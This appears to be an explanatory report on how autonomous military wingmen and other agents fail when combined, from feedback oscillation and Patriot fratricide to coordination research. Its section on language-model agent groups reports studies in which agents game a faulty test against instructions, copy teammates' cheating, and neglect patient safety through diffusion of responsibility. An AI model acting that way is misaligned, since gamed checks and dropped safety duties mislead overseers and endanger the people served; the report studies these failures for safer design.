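Making smaller corrections requires no communication between aircraft. If each aircraft removes only 0.2 of the error at each step, up to nine can fly together and still settle. However, a lone aircraft then corrects its error more slowly. It takes fourteen steps to bring a 100-metre error below 5 metres, compared with two steps for an aircraft that removes 0.8 of the error each time.

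The timing of the corrections matters as well as their size. If the three aircraft keep their 0.8 corrections but act in turn, each measuring the result of the one before, the error falls from 100 metres to 20, then 4, then 0.8 metres. Taking turns means that aircraft have to wait and must agree on an order.

### Reactions to each other's reactions

The corrections can be of different kinds. Ford (2012), in *Icebergs in the Clouds*, imagined a company that rents two servers and once a minute shifts traffic towards the less busy one. Without the company's knowledge, the hardware's owner also speeds up busy processors and slows idle ones once a minute to save power. Each routine is stable on its own. Together, when server 1 is slightly too busy, the company moves work away from it while the owner speeds it up. This leaves server 1 further below its proper load than it had been above it, so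 both routines make larger corrections in the opposite direction. Soon all the traffic swings from one server to the other, and half the capacity is wasted.

Ford called the example contrived and thought that testers might catch it. The limits of the remedies are more worrying. Engineers know how to stabilise interacting control loops, but their methods generally assume that one party can see all the loops, and cloud companies keep theirs secret. Rival makers of mission autonomy have the same motive for secrecy, but the Air Force is a customer of all of them, so it is better placed than a cloud tenant to demand the details.

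Something similar could happen between wingmen with different roles. A sensing aircraft might move away from a jamming aircraft to receive signals more clearly, while the jammer moved away to stop interfering with it. The gap would grow too wide and both would turn back. If their corrections were large enough, the distance between them would never settle.

### A crowded radio link

Aircraft that never manoeuvre near each other may still share radio bandwidth. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines how a temporary disturbance can leave a shared service permanently overloaded. Its simulated server can handle 35 requests per step and normally receives 30. A program acting for the clients resends any request that has gone unanswered for four steps. The server recovers from a short surge in demand, but a longer surge delays replies beyond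 four steps, so every request is sent at least twice and 30 requests per step become 60 or more. The server then spends much of its time on repeats of requests it has already answered, and the backlog keeps growing even after new demand returns to 30.

If a formation's radio link worked this way, a burst of jamming could leave it unusable long after the jamming stopped. This could happen even though it is sensible for each aircraft to repeat an unanswered message and for the link to handle messages in the order they arrive.

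Farahbakhsh and colleagues call the underlying flaw a metastable fault, a cycle in which parts that would each settle alone keep unsettling one another. It can appear as something other than congestion, such as the swings in the number of active servers at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. Operators have repeatedly found that only drastic measures, such as a restart or cutting off communication, end such a failure once it has begun, and neither is attractive during a mission. Preventing the failure is less disruptive. The senders can wait longer after each failed attempt, which adds delay, or the server can avoid that delay by handling new requests before repeats.

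### Late and inconsistent pictures

Delayed measurements can make an otherwise stable group unstable. If measurements in the spacing example are one step old, a lone aircraft still settles, though slowly, but a pair does not. An error that has stood at 100 metres becomes −60, −220, −124, 228 and then 426 metres over the next five steps. With fresh measurements, the group settles if its corrections total less than twice the measured error, but with a one-step delay they must total less than the measured error itself. A pair could therefore pass every test over a fast link and fail over a slow one.

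Delay also leads to poor choices between shared resources. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005), in *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, studied groups with no central controller, whose members get outdated information about how busy each resource is. Four wingmen might hear that one relay aircraft is idle and another is full, and all switch to the idle one. By the next report, that one is full and the other is idle, so all four switch back. The researchers proposed selective misinformation, which gives agents different beliefs so that they do not all move at once. Few pilots would want deliberately false information on the network they use to locate the enemy.

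Natural swarms seem to get the same protection from imperfect senses. Clough (2002), in the US Air Force Research Laboratory paper *UAV Swarming?*, observed that individual animals respond at slightly different thresholds, so the group changes its behaviour smoothly and is less likely to oscillate. Identical aircraft with identical software lack that variety, so buying every wingman from one vendor would reduce the risk of mismatched assumptions but increase the risk that all the aircraft react at the same instant.

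Aircraft can also have different pictures of the situation at the same moment. If a target flies at 300 metres per second and one wingman's report is two seconds older than another's, their positions for the target differ by 600 metres. Even if each wingman calculates correctly from its own data, they may count one target as two and fire at both, or each may calculate that the other is closer and leave the target alone.

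### Perrow, Leveson and Mogul

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that technologies with two qualities will have accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in complex ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. In Perrow's leading example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. From other readings, the operators concluded that the reactor had too much water, and they cut back the emergency cooling.

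Perrow saw a dilemma in managing such systems, because unforeseen interactions call for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for central control and rehearsed responses. Exercise planners reduce both problems by separating packages with altitude blocks and gaps in time, which keep them from affecting one another and leave room for mistakes. Planners can separate the wingmen within a group only so far, because aircraft that could not affect each other could not benefit from working together either. Critics such as Andrew Hopkins complain that Perrow gave no clear way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes the theory better at explaining old accidents than at predicting new ones.

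Perrow described accidents that begin when small failures combine. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that an accident can happen without any component failing. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system, and nobody can tell whether a plant is safe by examining one valve. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Its legs probably produced a brief, normal signal as they unfolded. The software registered the signal as a landing, because its engineers had been told to expect such a signal at touchdown, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

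In Leveson's method, analysts state the limits that the whole system must stay within, such as a minimum separation, then identify which commands could breach them and in what circumstances. In the spacing example, "close up by 80 metres" is safe when one aircraft issues it but unsafe when three do so at once. Testing only whether each aircraft issues the right command will not reveal this hazard.

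Software engineers have collected cases of their own. Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), called for better ways to anticipate and diagnose such failures, starting with a catalogue. Its main kinds include:

- Thrashing: a system spends its capacity on switching between jobs instead of doing them.
- Unwanted synchronisation: parts that should act at different times fall into step.
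- Unwanted oscillation: the system swings back and forth, as the three wingmen do.
- Deadlock: each part waits for another, so none moves.
- Livelock: the parts keep responding to each other but get nothing done.

Mogul's examples include London's Millennium Footbridge, which swayed slightly when it opened in 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to the sway, and their steps made it sway more. Another example is route flap damping, a rule under which Internet routers ignored any route that kept changing. News of a single change reaches a well-connected site along many paths, so routers counted it many times and penalised sites for being well connected. Most operators turned the rule off. These anecdotes were chosen because something went wrong, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

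### Are these just design errors?

Gomez (2009), one of the Brown University students who reviewed Mogul's paper, objected in *11/3 Reviews* that ants and drivers act without knowing what the whole system is doing, whereas software generally has an author who does know. If the author fails to foresee what the program will do, that is simply a bug. Another student, James Tavares, reacted to many of the paper's examples with "that's a bad design; someone should fix that bug". The computer scientist John Rushby has some sympathy with this view. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, he suspects that talk of emergence is "more glitter than substance" and traces all such failures to ignorance of what the parts do, how they interact, or what people will require of the whole.

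The spacing example partly supports the objection. Somebody decided to add the requests together without limiting the total, and a competent reviewer could have found that mistake with a line of algebra.

The fault lies in how the aircraft interact, not in any one of them. Rushby describes how engineers can verify that A works with B and that A works with C, yet the three can fail together because C affects how A and B interact. For this reason, Rushby notes, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines. A formation is also a whole, but its members can change from one sortie to the next, and there are soon more possible combinations than anyone could test.

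Some systems have no developer who sees the whole, because separate firms write the mission autonomy and each sees only its own part. Their tools may not help much. Winikoff (2012), in *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems*, found that methods for building software agents concentrated on the single agent, and that techniques for designing interactions between agents were not ready for real applications.

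The Open University's *Increasing complication, complexity and risk* distinguishes surprises that designers overlooked but could have foreseen from those that nobody could have foreseen. Most of the failures above were foreseeable, so the objectors are right that better engineering would prevent many of them. But that engineering has to cover the whole group of aircraft, and someone must be responsible for it. When the wingmen come from several vendors, the Air Force is the only obvious candidate.

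### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, and in 2003 it could operate almost automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly jets and killed three aircrew. Between the two incidents, an American F-16's instruments warned its pilot of a hostile radar. The pilot fired at it and hit a Patriot battery's radar, but no one was injured.

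The first jet was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, identified several causes. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the battery's radio challenge and marked the aircraft as friendly, had probably failed without the aircrew noticing. The battery's computer used the jet's flight path to classify it as a radar-homing missile. The criteria for that class were broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. The battery was also working alone, with no direct link to headquarters and the wider picture there, because its communications equipment was still in transit. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board thought that if they had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado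 as its path changed.

This fits Perrow's account closely. The transponder failure was a simple fault, the missing equipment was a logistics failure, and the broad criteria were a poor design choice. Their interaction was deadly because the weakness in each safeguard was tolerable only while the others worked.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after operators saw what appeared to be an incoming ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, in *Army of None* (2018), attributes the false track to interference between Patriot radars, which the advance on Baghdad had left in an unusual arrangement. If he is right, the accident began with interaction in the strict sense, because the radars disrupted one another although none was broken. People and automation then responded to the false track by launching a missile.

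In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance. The Patriot's designers had expected heavy missile attacks and made the system largely automatic. In Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties, so even a very rare mistake had millions of chances to occur. The task force wanted operators to have more control. It also noted that many training exercises had already shown that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly.

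### Drone boats off California, 2025

In the summer of 2025 the US Navy tested autonomous boats off California, with hulls and software from competing firms. Reuters reported in August that one boat had stalled during a July test. While officials tried to fix its software, another ran into its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Saronic had built one of the boats and BlackSea the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes video of the stalled boat adrift and the other approaching at high speed.

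The stall was clearly a fault. The failure to avoid the motionless boat looks like a second fault, by the moving boat or its supervisors, since the moving boat would presumably have hit a drifting fishing boat too. There is no public account of why it kept going, so an interaction between the two boats may have contributed, but the reported events can be explained without one.

Interaction played a larger part in an accident some weeks earlier, on 23 June, when a drone boat capsized the support boat towing it out of harbour and threw the captain into the water. The Navy command responsible told DefenseScoop (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*) that an "inadvertent command" had started the engine. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes a fuller account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in which an operator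 on the dock mistakenly sent a message that released the lock on the drone's autonomy mode. The software, from L3Harris, then applied its rule to stay 80 metres from every other object, including the boat towing it. It could not obey that rule while the tow rope was shorter than 80 metres. The drone sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side until the towboat overturned. It then headed back towards the captain, for reasons that remain unclear, and the captain of another towboat steered between them.

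Human error started this accident, and weak safeguards let it continue, since the towboat's captain had no way to take control of the drone. But the keep-away rule was sensible in open water and became dangerous only when combined with the rope. The Navy's partners added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its mode prominently. Those changes make such an error less likely, but the rule would still be dangerous for a boat under tow.

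A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents combined software failures with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside firms. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, which said that it stood behind its product and that the operator in the June accident was not its employee. Every CCA that carries one firm's mission autonomy in another firm's airframe has the same kind of interface between one company's vehicle and another's software.

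## What happens when separately trained agents are put together?

An engineer could look up the drone boat's 80-metre rule, but software that learns by trial and error picks up habits that nobody wrote. If it always trains with the same partners, it also comes to rely on their habits, because its best move depends on what they usually do. Many of these habits are arbitrary, and they cause no trouble until the software is paired with a partner that has different ones.

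### Pass left or pass right

Suppose two aircraft meet head-on in a narrow corridor, and each can swerve to its own left or right. They clear each other if both swerve left or both swerve right. If one swerves left and the other right, they head for the same side of the corridor. A safe pass scores 1 and a conflict scores 0.

A developer who trains two such aircraft together will get a pair that always passes left or one that always passes right. Either pair scores 1, so testing it on its own reveals no weakness. But an aircraft from a left-passing pair and one from a right-passing pair score 0 together. Passing on a particular side is a convention, an arbitrary choice that works only if every member of the group makes the same one.

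If each developer's training settles on left or right by chance, aircraft from two developers match half the time. Four aircraft from four developers all match only one time in eight. Teamwork involves many such choices. If there are ten independent ones, two developers' aircraft agree on all of them only one time in 1,024.

Choosing a side at random would not help, because it scores 0.5 on average with any partner. Watching the partner's first move works if only one of the two aircraft does it. If both do, they may keep dodging the same way, as people sometimes do in a hallway.

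When two aircraft approach head-on, the rules of the air require both pilots to turn right, and developers can program that in. Conventions that form during training are harder to handle because perhaps nobody noticed that there was a choice to make.

### The same message with two meanings

A shared message format lets different vendors' programs read each other's reports, but it does not determine what a report implies. For example, one vendor's wingmen might learn in training to report a target only when they are about to attack it, and to leave alone any target that a teammate has reported. Another vendor's wingmen might learn to report everything they detect. In a mixed pair, the second vendor's aircraft reports a target that it does not intend to attack, the first vendor's aircraft leaves it alone, and the target escapes even though every message had the right format and gave the right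 position.

The risk to CCAs depends on how much of each vendor's mission autonomy is learned and on what the vendors agree on beforehand. Hand-written tactics can also contain arbitrary choices, but a developer can search the code for them. In a trained neural network, the same choice may be spread across millions of parameters and so be harder to find.

### Practice partners and strangers

Researchers have terms for the different ways of training and testing a team:

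- In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself.
- Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. If they score much lower than they did in self-play, they were relying on conventions from their own training.
- Zero-shot coordination means working well with an unfamiliar partner at the first attempt, without practising together.
- Ad hoc teamwork means joining teammates that the agent did not train with, usually with some chance to study them and adapt.

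In the passing example, the self-play score is 1 and the average cross-play score is 0.5.

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) presented ad hoc teamwork as a challenge for the field. They expected agents to work increasingly with teammates programmed by other people, so that nobody could develop a team strategy in advance. Ordinary teams have what Stone called a "locker room agreement", made before the match. A large force exercise is between the two cases because crews and developers can agree on some things before a sortie, but a wingman then has to work with the teammates it meets.

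### From Overcooked to Hanabi

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, turned the video game *Overcooked* into a test of teamwork. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it for a shared reward. The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in a population of agents, then paired them with a program that imitated human players. Both kinds of agent did very well with their own training partners and much worse with this program.

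An agent that had trained with a different imitation of human play did better. In a study with 60 people, it outperformed both other kinds of agent in three of the five kitchen layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the other agents' habits.

The passing problem appeared almost unchanged in one kitchen, where the cooks had to move around a ring. The self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise. When a human went in the opposite direction, the two kept colliding until the human gave way.

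Self-play has produced superhuman players of games such as Go, where the other player is an opponent. A strong player who has planned for the opponent's best moves only benefits from an unexpected mistake, but a partner's unexpected move can spoil a joint plan. An air combat program that beats every opponent may therefore still be a poor teammate for an aircraft it did not train with.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues measured the problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. Agents that train together can turn these hints into a private code. One agent used a certain colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, but an agent from another training run took the same hint as an instruction to play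 the second card.

The researchers trained 12 agents by each of four methods, varying the design of the neural network and the random starting point. Their average scores were:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary self-play** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **With Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **With a card-prediction task** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **With both additions** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

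Other-Play discourages private codes by shuffling the names of the colours separately for each player during training, so a code that depends on one particular colour stops working. The card-prediction task makes an agent learn whether each of its own cards is worth playing, which encourages it to rely on what hints literally reveal. The self-play scores are almost identical in all four rows, so those scores alone would give a developer no reason to prefer one method to another.

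Other-Play gives up some reward to make coordination with strangers more likely, as a simpler game shows. Two players who have never met each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the 1-point levers, so two that trained separately match only one time in nine. Other-Play agents choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one a stranger could also single out. For wingmen, the equivalent would be a slightly slower manoeuvre that any partner could work out.

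The collapse to 2.52 may not be typical. An earlier self-play agent, selected by the researchers for its good cross-play, averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random starting point. But it scored only 9.15 with 20 members of a board game club, compared with 15.75 for the best Other-Play agent. Its high score with similar agents was therefore weak evidence that it would work well with unfamiliar partners.

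### What newer methods achieve

Other-Play helps two developers only if both use it, but small differences in how they program it may not matter much. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) built 22 versions of the method for Yokai, another cooperative card game, and trained eight agents with each. They discarded 11 versions whose agents played badly even with their own partners. Among the rest, agents from different versions averaged 4.85 points together, and agents from separate runs of the same version averaged 4.89, a difference too small to be meaningful.

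This is encouraging for an air force that can make its vendors agree on a training method. But the same research group wrote all the versions, and the versions played only one game. Vendors might also use entirely different methods. Testing that case requires agents to play with partners trained with a different learning method, which *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) calls inter-algorithm cross-play.

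Another approach is to reward agents during training for keeping their choices fairly random. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that, in a simplified form of training, a large enough reward for randomness makes every run end with the same behaviour, so cross-play scores equal self-play scores. The method also gave the best cross-play results in Hanabi up to that time. However, cross-play and self-play scores can be equal and still low. In the passing game, an agent that treated left and right alike would choose each half the time, so it would conflict with any partner in half their encounters and score 0.5.

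Agents can also train with a wide range of partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained several *Overcooked* agents by self-play in many kitchens. They then trained a new agent with these partners, including unskilled copies saved early in training. In games with 73 people, the new agent scored higher than agents trained by five other methods, and the players rated it the most adaptable. Its training partners had split in the same way that Carroll and colleagues had seen seven years earlier. In one position in the ring kitchen, some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. Zhang and colleagues used this disagreement, because an agent that trains with both kinds of partner has to learn to recognise which kind it has met.

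A partner's behaviour can reveal its intentions before it acts. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes agents that observe what their partner is attending to and use this to settle on a shared choice. The direction of a wingman's sensors might give its teammates a similar clue. Vendors would have to agree to make that information available, and an enemy might be able to read it too.

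A more direct solution is to tell the agents the conventions. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) used language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write a player's strategy as a computer program and improve it through self-play. Their agents got the best results to date on Yokai and a harder version of *Overcooked*. For Hanabi, they described human players' conventions to the agents in plain English. The agents then worked better with a program that follows such conventions than earlier agents had.

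This may be the most practical of these approaches for wingmen, because squadrons already write down how their pilots should work together. Developers could give those standards to every vendor's software and test whether it follows them. But a written standard covers only the choices somebody has noticed. These card and cooking games are also all slower than an air battle and have fewer players.

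### Would a single vendor solve the problem?

Even if one vendor supplied all the mission autonomy, retraining the software from scratch might produce a version whose conventions don't match those of the previous one. Human pilots and allied aircraft would also still have their own conventions.

Some tasks require teammates to make different choices, which is difficult for identical agents. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine language-model agents that each chose a service to handle a request. A group could complete at most eight requests, and only if its members spread out across the services. The researchers included a number with each agent's instructions. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one, with the same set of numbers used in both cases.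 With two of the models, agents chose each service about equally often overall in both cases, but groups whose members received different numbers wasted less capacity.

Giving each wingman a different serial number, and a rule for using it to break ties, would similarly stop some identical aircraft from all choosing the same target. The best design may therefore give all the aircraft the same conventions about what signals mean, but deliberately vary which aircraft respond to them.

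### Strategies that nobody planned

Training can also produce tactics that surprise the developers. A well-known early case is the simulated game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. They rewarded one team for staying out of sight and the other for finding it. The arena contained movable boxes and ramps, but they gave no reward for using them.

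The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could move. Next, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter, and the hiders learned to lock the boxes as well. The researchers had not known that their simulator allowed box riding, which was possible because an agent could push itself along even when it was off the ground.

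Each tactic made sense only as a response to the one before. A hider from an early stage of training would not have learned to lock the ramps, so it could undo a more experienced teammate's work by leaving one unlocked. Wingmen running old and new versions of the same software could have a similar problem, even if the new version performed better in every test against an enemy.

The recent studies of learned air combat mostly leave this question open. In simulations by Dantas and colleagues, F-16s learned to support a partner from the same training run. Liu and colleagues tested their pair against unfamiliar opponents, but not with unfamiliar partners. A cross-play test would replace one member of the pair with an aircraft from another training run and see whether the baiting and the concentrated fire still worked.

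### Language-model agents in groups

In the autumn of 2026, three studies examined whether language-model agents that behave well alone also behave well together. These agents write software and make bookings, without anything like a wingman's flight limits, so their failure rates can't be used to predict an aircraft's. But the studies do test the general assumption that an agent that behaves well alone will also behave well in a group. If that assumption is false for some agents, air forces need separate evidence that it holds for theirs.

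Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied cheating in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents from writing code just to pass a test and told them to report any task they could not complete. Among agents running the model Vaid used most, 7 per cent cheated when working alone.

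Vaid then put agents in teams that could read a record of each other's earlier work. When the record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the automatic check had accepted the result, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work. Rejecting the cheats only partly helped. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

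A third of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, rather than to team membership itself. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents that read it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that did not read it cheated in 4 of 68.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, but none of these agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem. The choice of model mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

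A wingman could pick up a teammate's bad habit in this way only if its software used a record of what teammates had done and whether it was acceptable. The danger would be greater if wingmen learned from a shared library of past sorties, because one incorrectly scored exercise could make a forbidden shortcut look approved.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied neglect rather than cheating, following up a finding in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues). In one task, agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, because treating just enough sick patients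 to reach 95 per cent would have cost $1,445 per patient on average. The agents had to decide how far to put safety before cost.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With an older model, Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Neither a model's performance on its own nor its performance in a team on another task would have predicted these results.

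Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Team members concentrated on their own parts of the program and were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program or fix a danger they found. Differences in testing and in finding and fixing dangers statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, although they explained the news results less well.

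Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was appointing one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and having the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

Specialised wingmen divide their work in a similar way. A jamming aircraft might do its own job perfectly while blinding a sensing aircraft, and neither is designed to detect the overall effect. The pilot in command is the obvious person to notice it, but may not have enough information. Catching such problems would require a person or software with a view of the whole group and the authority to intervene.

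The agents in these two studies had a common task, but Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each agent its own user, and the users' goals competed for a scarce resource. They compared these teams with a single coordinator that served every user, in 77 scenarios across four settings. In one setting, researchers shared a limited budget of computing time. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while a single coordinator achieved 64 per cent. A larger share of agents also stayed idle in larger teams. With GPT-5.6-sol, 82 per cent of agents did something in teams of four, but only 25 per cent did in teams of sixteen.

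In a simulated clinic where agents booked urgent patients into a full calendar, Opus 5 teams succeeded less often with direct messages (69.5 per cent) than without them (81.0 per cent). Teams without direct messages could still share information through the calendar and patients' notes. Clearer instructions on when to book and how to use information from other callers raised the messaging teams' success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent. A team's poor result may therefore be due to bad procedures rather than a basic limit on what its members can do together.

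Unlike these agents, wingmen under one pilot share a goal. The agents are more like packages in a large force exercise that belong to different squadrons and compete for the same tanker aircraft or slot of airspace.

Agents in any group, whatever its goals, could fail by acting before they have read a teammate's message. When agents arranged shared meals and trips, they nearly always sent a user's special request to the agent that would place the order, but that agent often committed to the order before the message had entered its working context. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with a block on ordering until the agent had read all its messages. The agents then honoured the request in 73.1 per cent of these cases, compared with 45.5 per cent when rerun without the block. A similar check could stop a wingman from firing before it had processed a teammate's warning, if the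 aircraft had time to wait.

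## Why does a good record in one setting not carry over to another?

A wingman that has flown a hundred sorties without trouble did so with a particular version of its software, in particular conditions and beside particular partners. Before relying on that record in next month's exercise, an air force has to work out how much of it still applies. It also has to consider what the record measured, because knowing how often an aircraft did its job is different from being able to predict what it will do.

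### Reliable but unpredictable, and the reverse

A wingman can be reliable but hard to predict. Given ten minutes to search a valley, it might find the target on 99 sorties out of 100 but take a different route each time. The pilot who ordered the search may not care which route it takes, but the crew of another aircraft crossing the valley will. Another wingman, with a misaligned sensor, might report every target 200 metres too far north, so its reports are predictable but always wrong until somebody corrects for the error.

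Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, apply the term "predictability" to correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones, so an unexpected success also makes a system less predictable. Engineers long worked without a separate definition of predictability. According to IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, they need one now only because the usual reliability standards are no longer enough for increasingly autonomous machines.

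Predictability also depends on the setting and the observer. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) asks what level of predictability is appropriate "in any given instance of use". Summarising the study's findings in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) write that predictability varies with the environment and with how well the people involved understand the system, and that it is neither static nor universally measurable. A developer who has replayed a manoeuvre many times may know exactly when a wingman will turn, while a tanker pilot passing nearby has no idea.

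Two aircraft can have the same failure rate but differ in predictability. Suppose each fails on 1 per cent of sorties, the first at random and the second whenever it faces low sun over water. In an exercise over the sea at dawn, the second would fail every time. A commander who knows about the glare can send the second aircraft elsewhere and hardly ever see it fail, but can do nothing to prevent the first aircraft's failures.

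### Trusting equipment and trusting people

Roff and Danks (2018) point out in *Trust but Verify* that one type of trust depends only on judging something predictable or reliable, and that this type suits any artefact. In their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they argue that it is not enough for a battlefield because it works only in known contexts. Soldiers can trust a vehicle this way, but they need to trust one another in situations that no training covered, which requires knowing why a comrade acts.

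Soldiers struggle to predict what an autonomous weapon will do because it can do new things even in a familiar context. It also lacks human beliefs and desires, so they can't work out why it acts by imagining themselves in its place. Roff and Danks conclude that, for the near future, more autonomy paradoxically means less trust. They suggest giving the weapon a specialist handler, as armies do with animals, and training it with its whole unit. They also suggest changing how armed forces develop and buy such systems so that everyone understands them.

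The argument concerns weapons that select and attack targets without a human, which have more autonomy than a CCA. But the difficulty comes from a machine making its own plans, which mission autonomy also does.

Some later experience suggests that people can learn a machine's reasons. At the panel transcribed by the Air & Space Forces Association, Shannon Pallone of the US Space Force said her team had to remove a system's automation because battle managers couldn't understand its answers. The team could restore it once the battle managers could explain to their superiors which factors had gone into a recommendation. McFarland notes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that people who discuss trust accept some uncertainty about what an AI system will do, whereas lawyers usually ask whether humans can reliably guide it. A commander who can reliably redirect a wingman needs to trust it less,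 but this requires a working radio and enough time to use it.

### A failure rate is an average

Suppose a wingman fails in 0.1 per cent of routine cases and 10 per cent of unusual ones. Its overall failure rate then depends on what share of its cases are unusual.

| Setting | Unusual cases | Failures in routine cases | Failures in unusual cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test programme** | 1% | 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.099% | 0.01 × 10% = 0.1% | about 0.2% |
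| **Exercise** | 40% | 0.60 × 0.1% = 0.06% | 0.40 × 10% = 4% | about 4.1% |

The same software fails about twenty times as often in the exercise, although the testers' figure of 0.2 per cent was correct for their mix of cases. An enemy that learns which cases cause trouble and manages to create them every time can raise the rate further, to 10 per cent.

Four wingmen in one formation also face the same weather, jamming and enemy, so they tend to meet unusual cases together. If each failed on 4.1 per cent of sorties, independently of the others, two or more would fail on the same sortie about 0.9 per cent of the time. If instead all four face an unusual case or none does, that figure rises to 2.1 per cent, although each aircraft's own failure rate is unchanged.

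If testers report the two rates separately, a planner can calculate the overall failure rate for any mix of cases, as long as every kind of case in the mix has been tested. Suppose 55 per cent of the cases in the exercise are routine, 40 per cent are unusual and 5 per cent are of an entirely new kind. The overall failure rate could be anywhere from 4.1 to 9.1 per cent, depending on how often the wingmen fail in the new cases, and the test record can't narrow that range.

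Engineers use the terms "distribution shift" and "domain shift" when a system is used in conditions that differ from those in which it was trained or tested. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) treats it as certain that AI models in service will meet conditions missing from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. In announcing a later study by Holland Michel, UNIDIR observed that the missing data are hard to collect in war because the conditions are harsh and changeable and many people are trying to interfere.

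One defence is to define the conditions in which a system is meant to work, called its operational design domain, and keep it inside them. Developers of self-driving cars do this. Jonathan Hudgins of Google told the same panel as Pallone that Waymo, its sister company, never starts a service in a new city without first putting a driver in the seat. For a wingman, the domain might specify the shapes of patrol area, the sensors, the number of aircraft nearby and whether satellite navigation is available. Unlike a self-driving car, a wingman faces an enemy with every reason to push it outside its domain.

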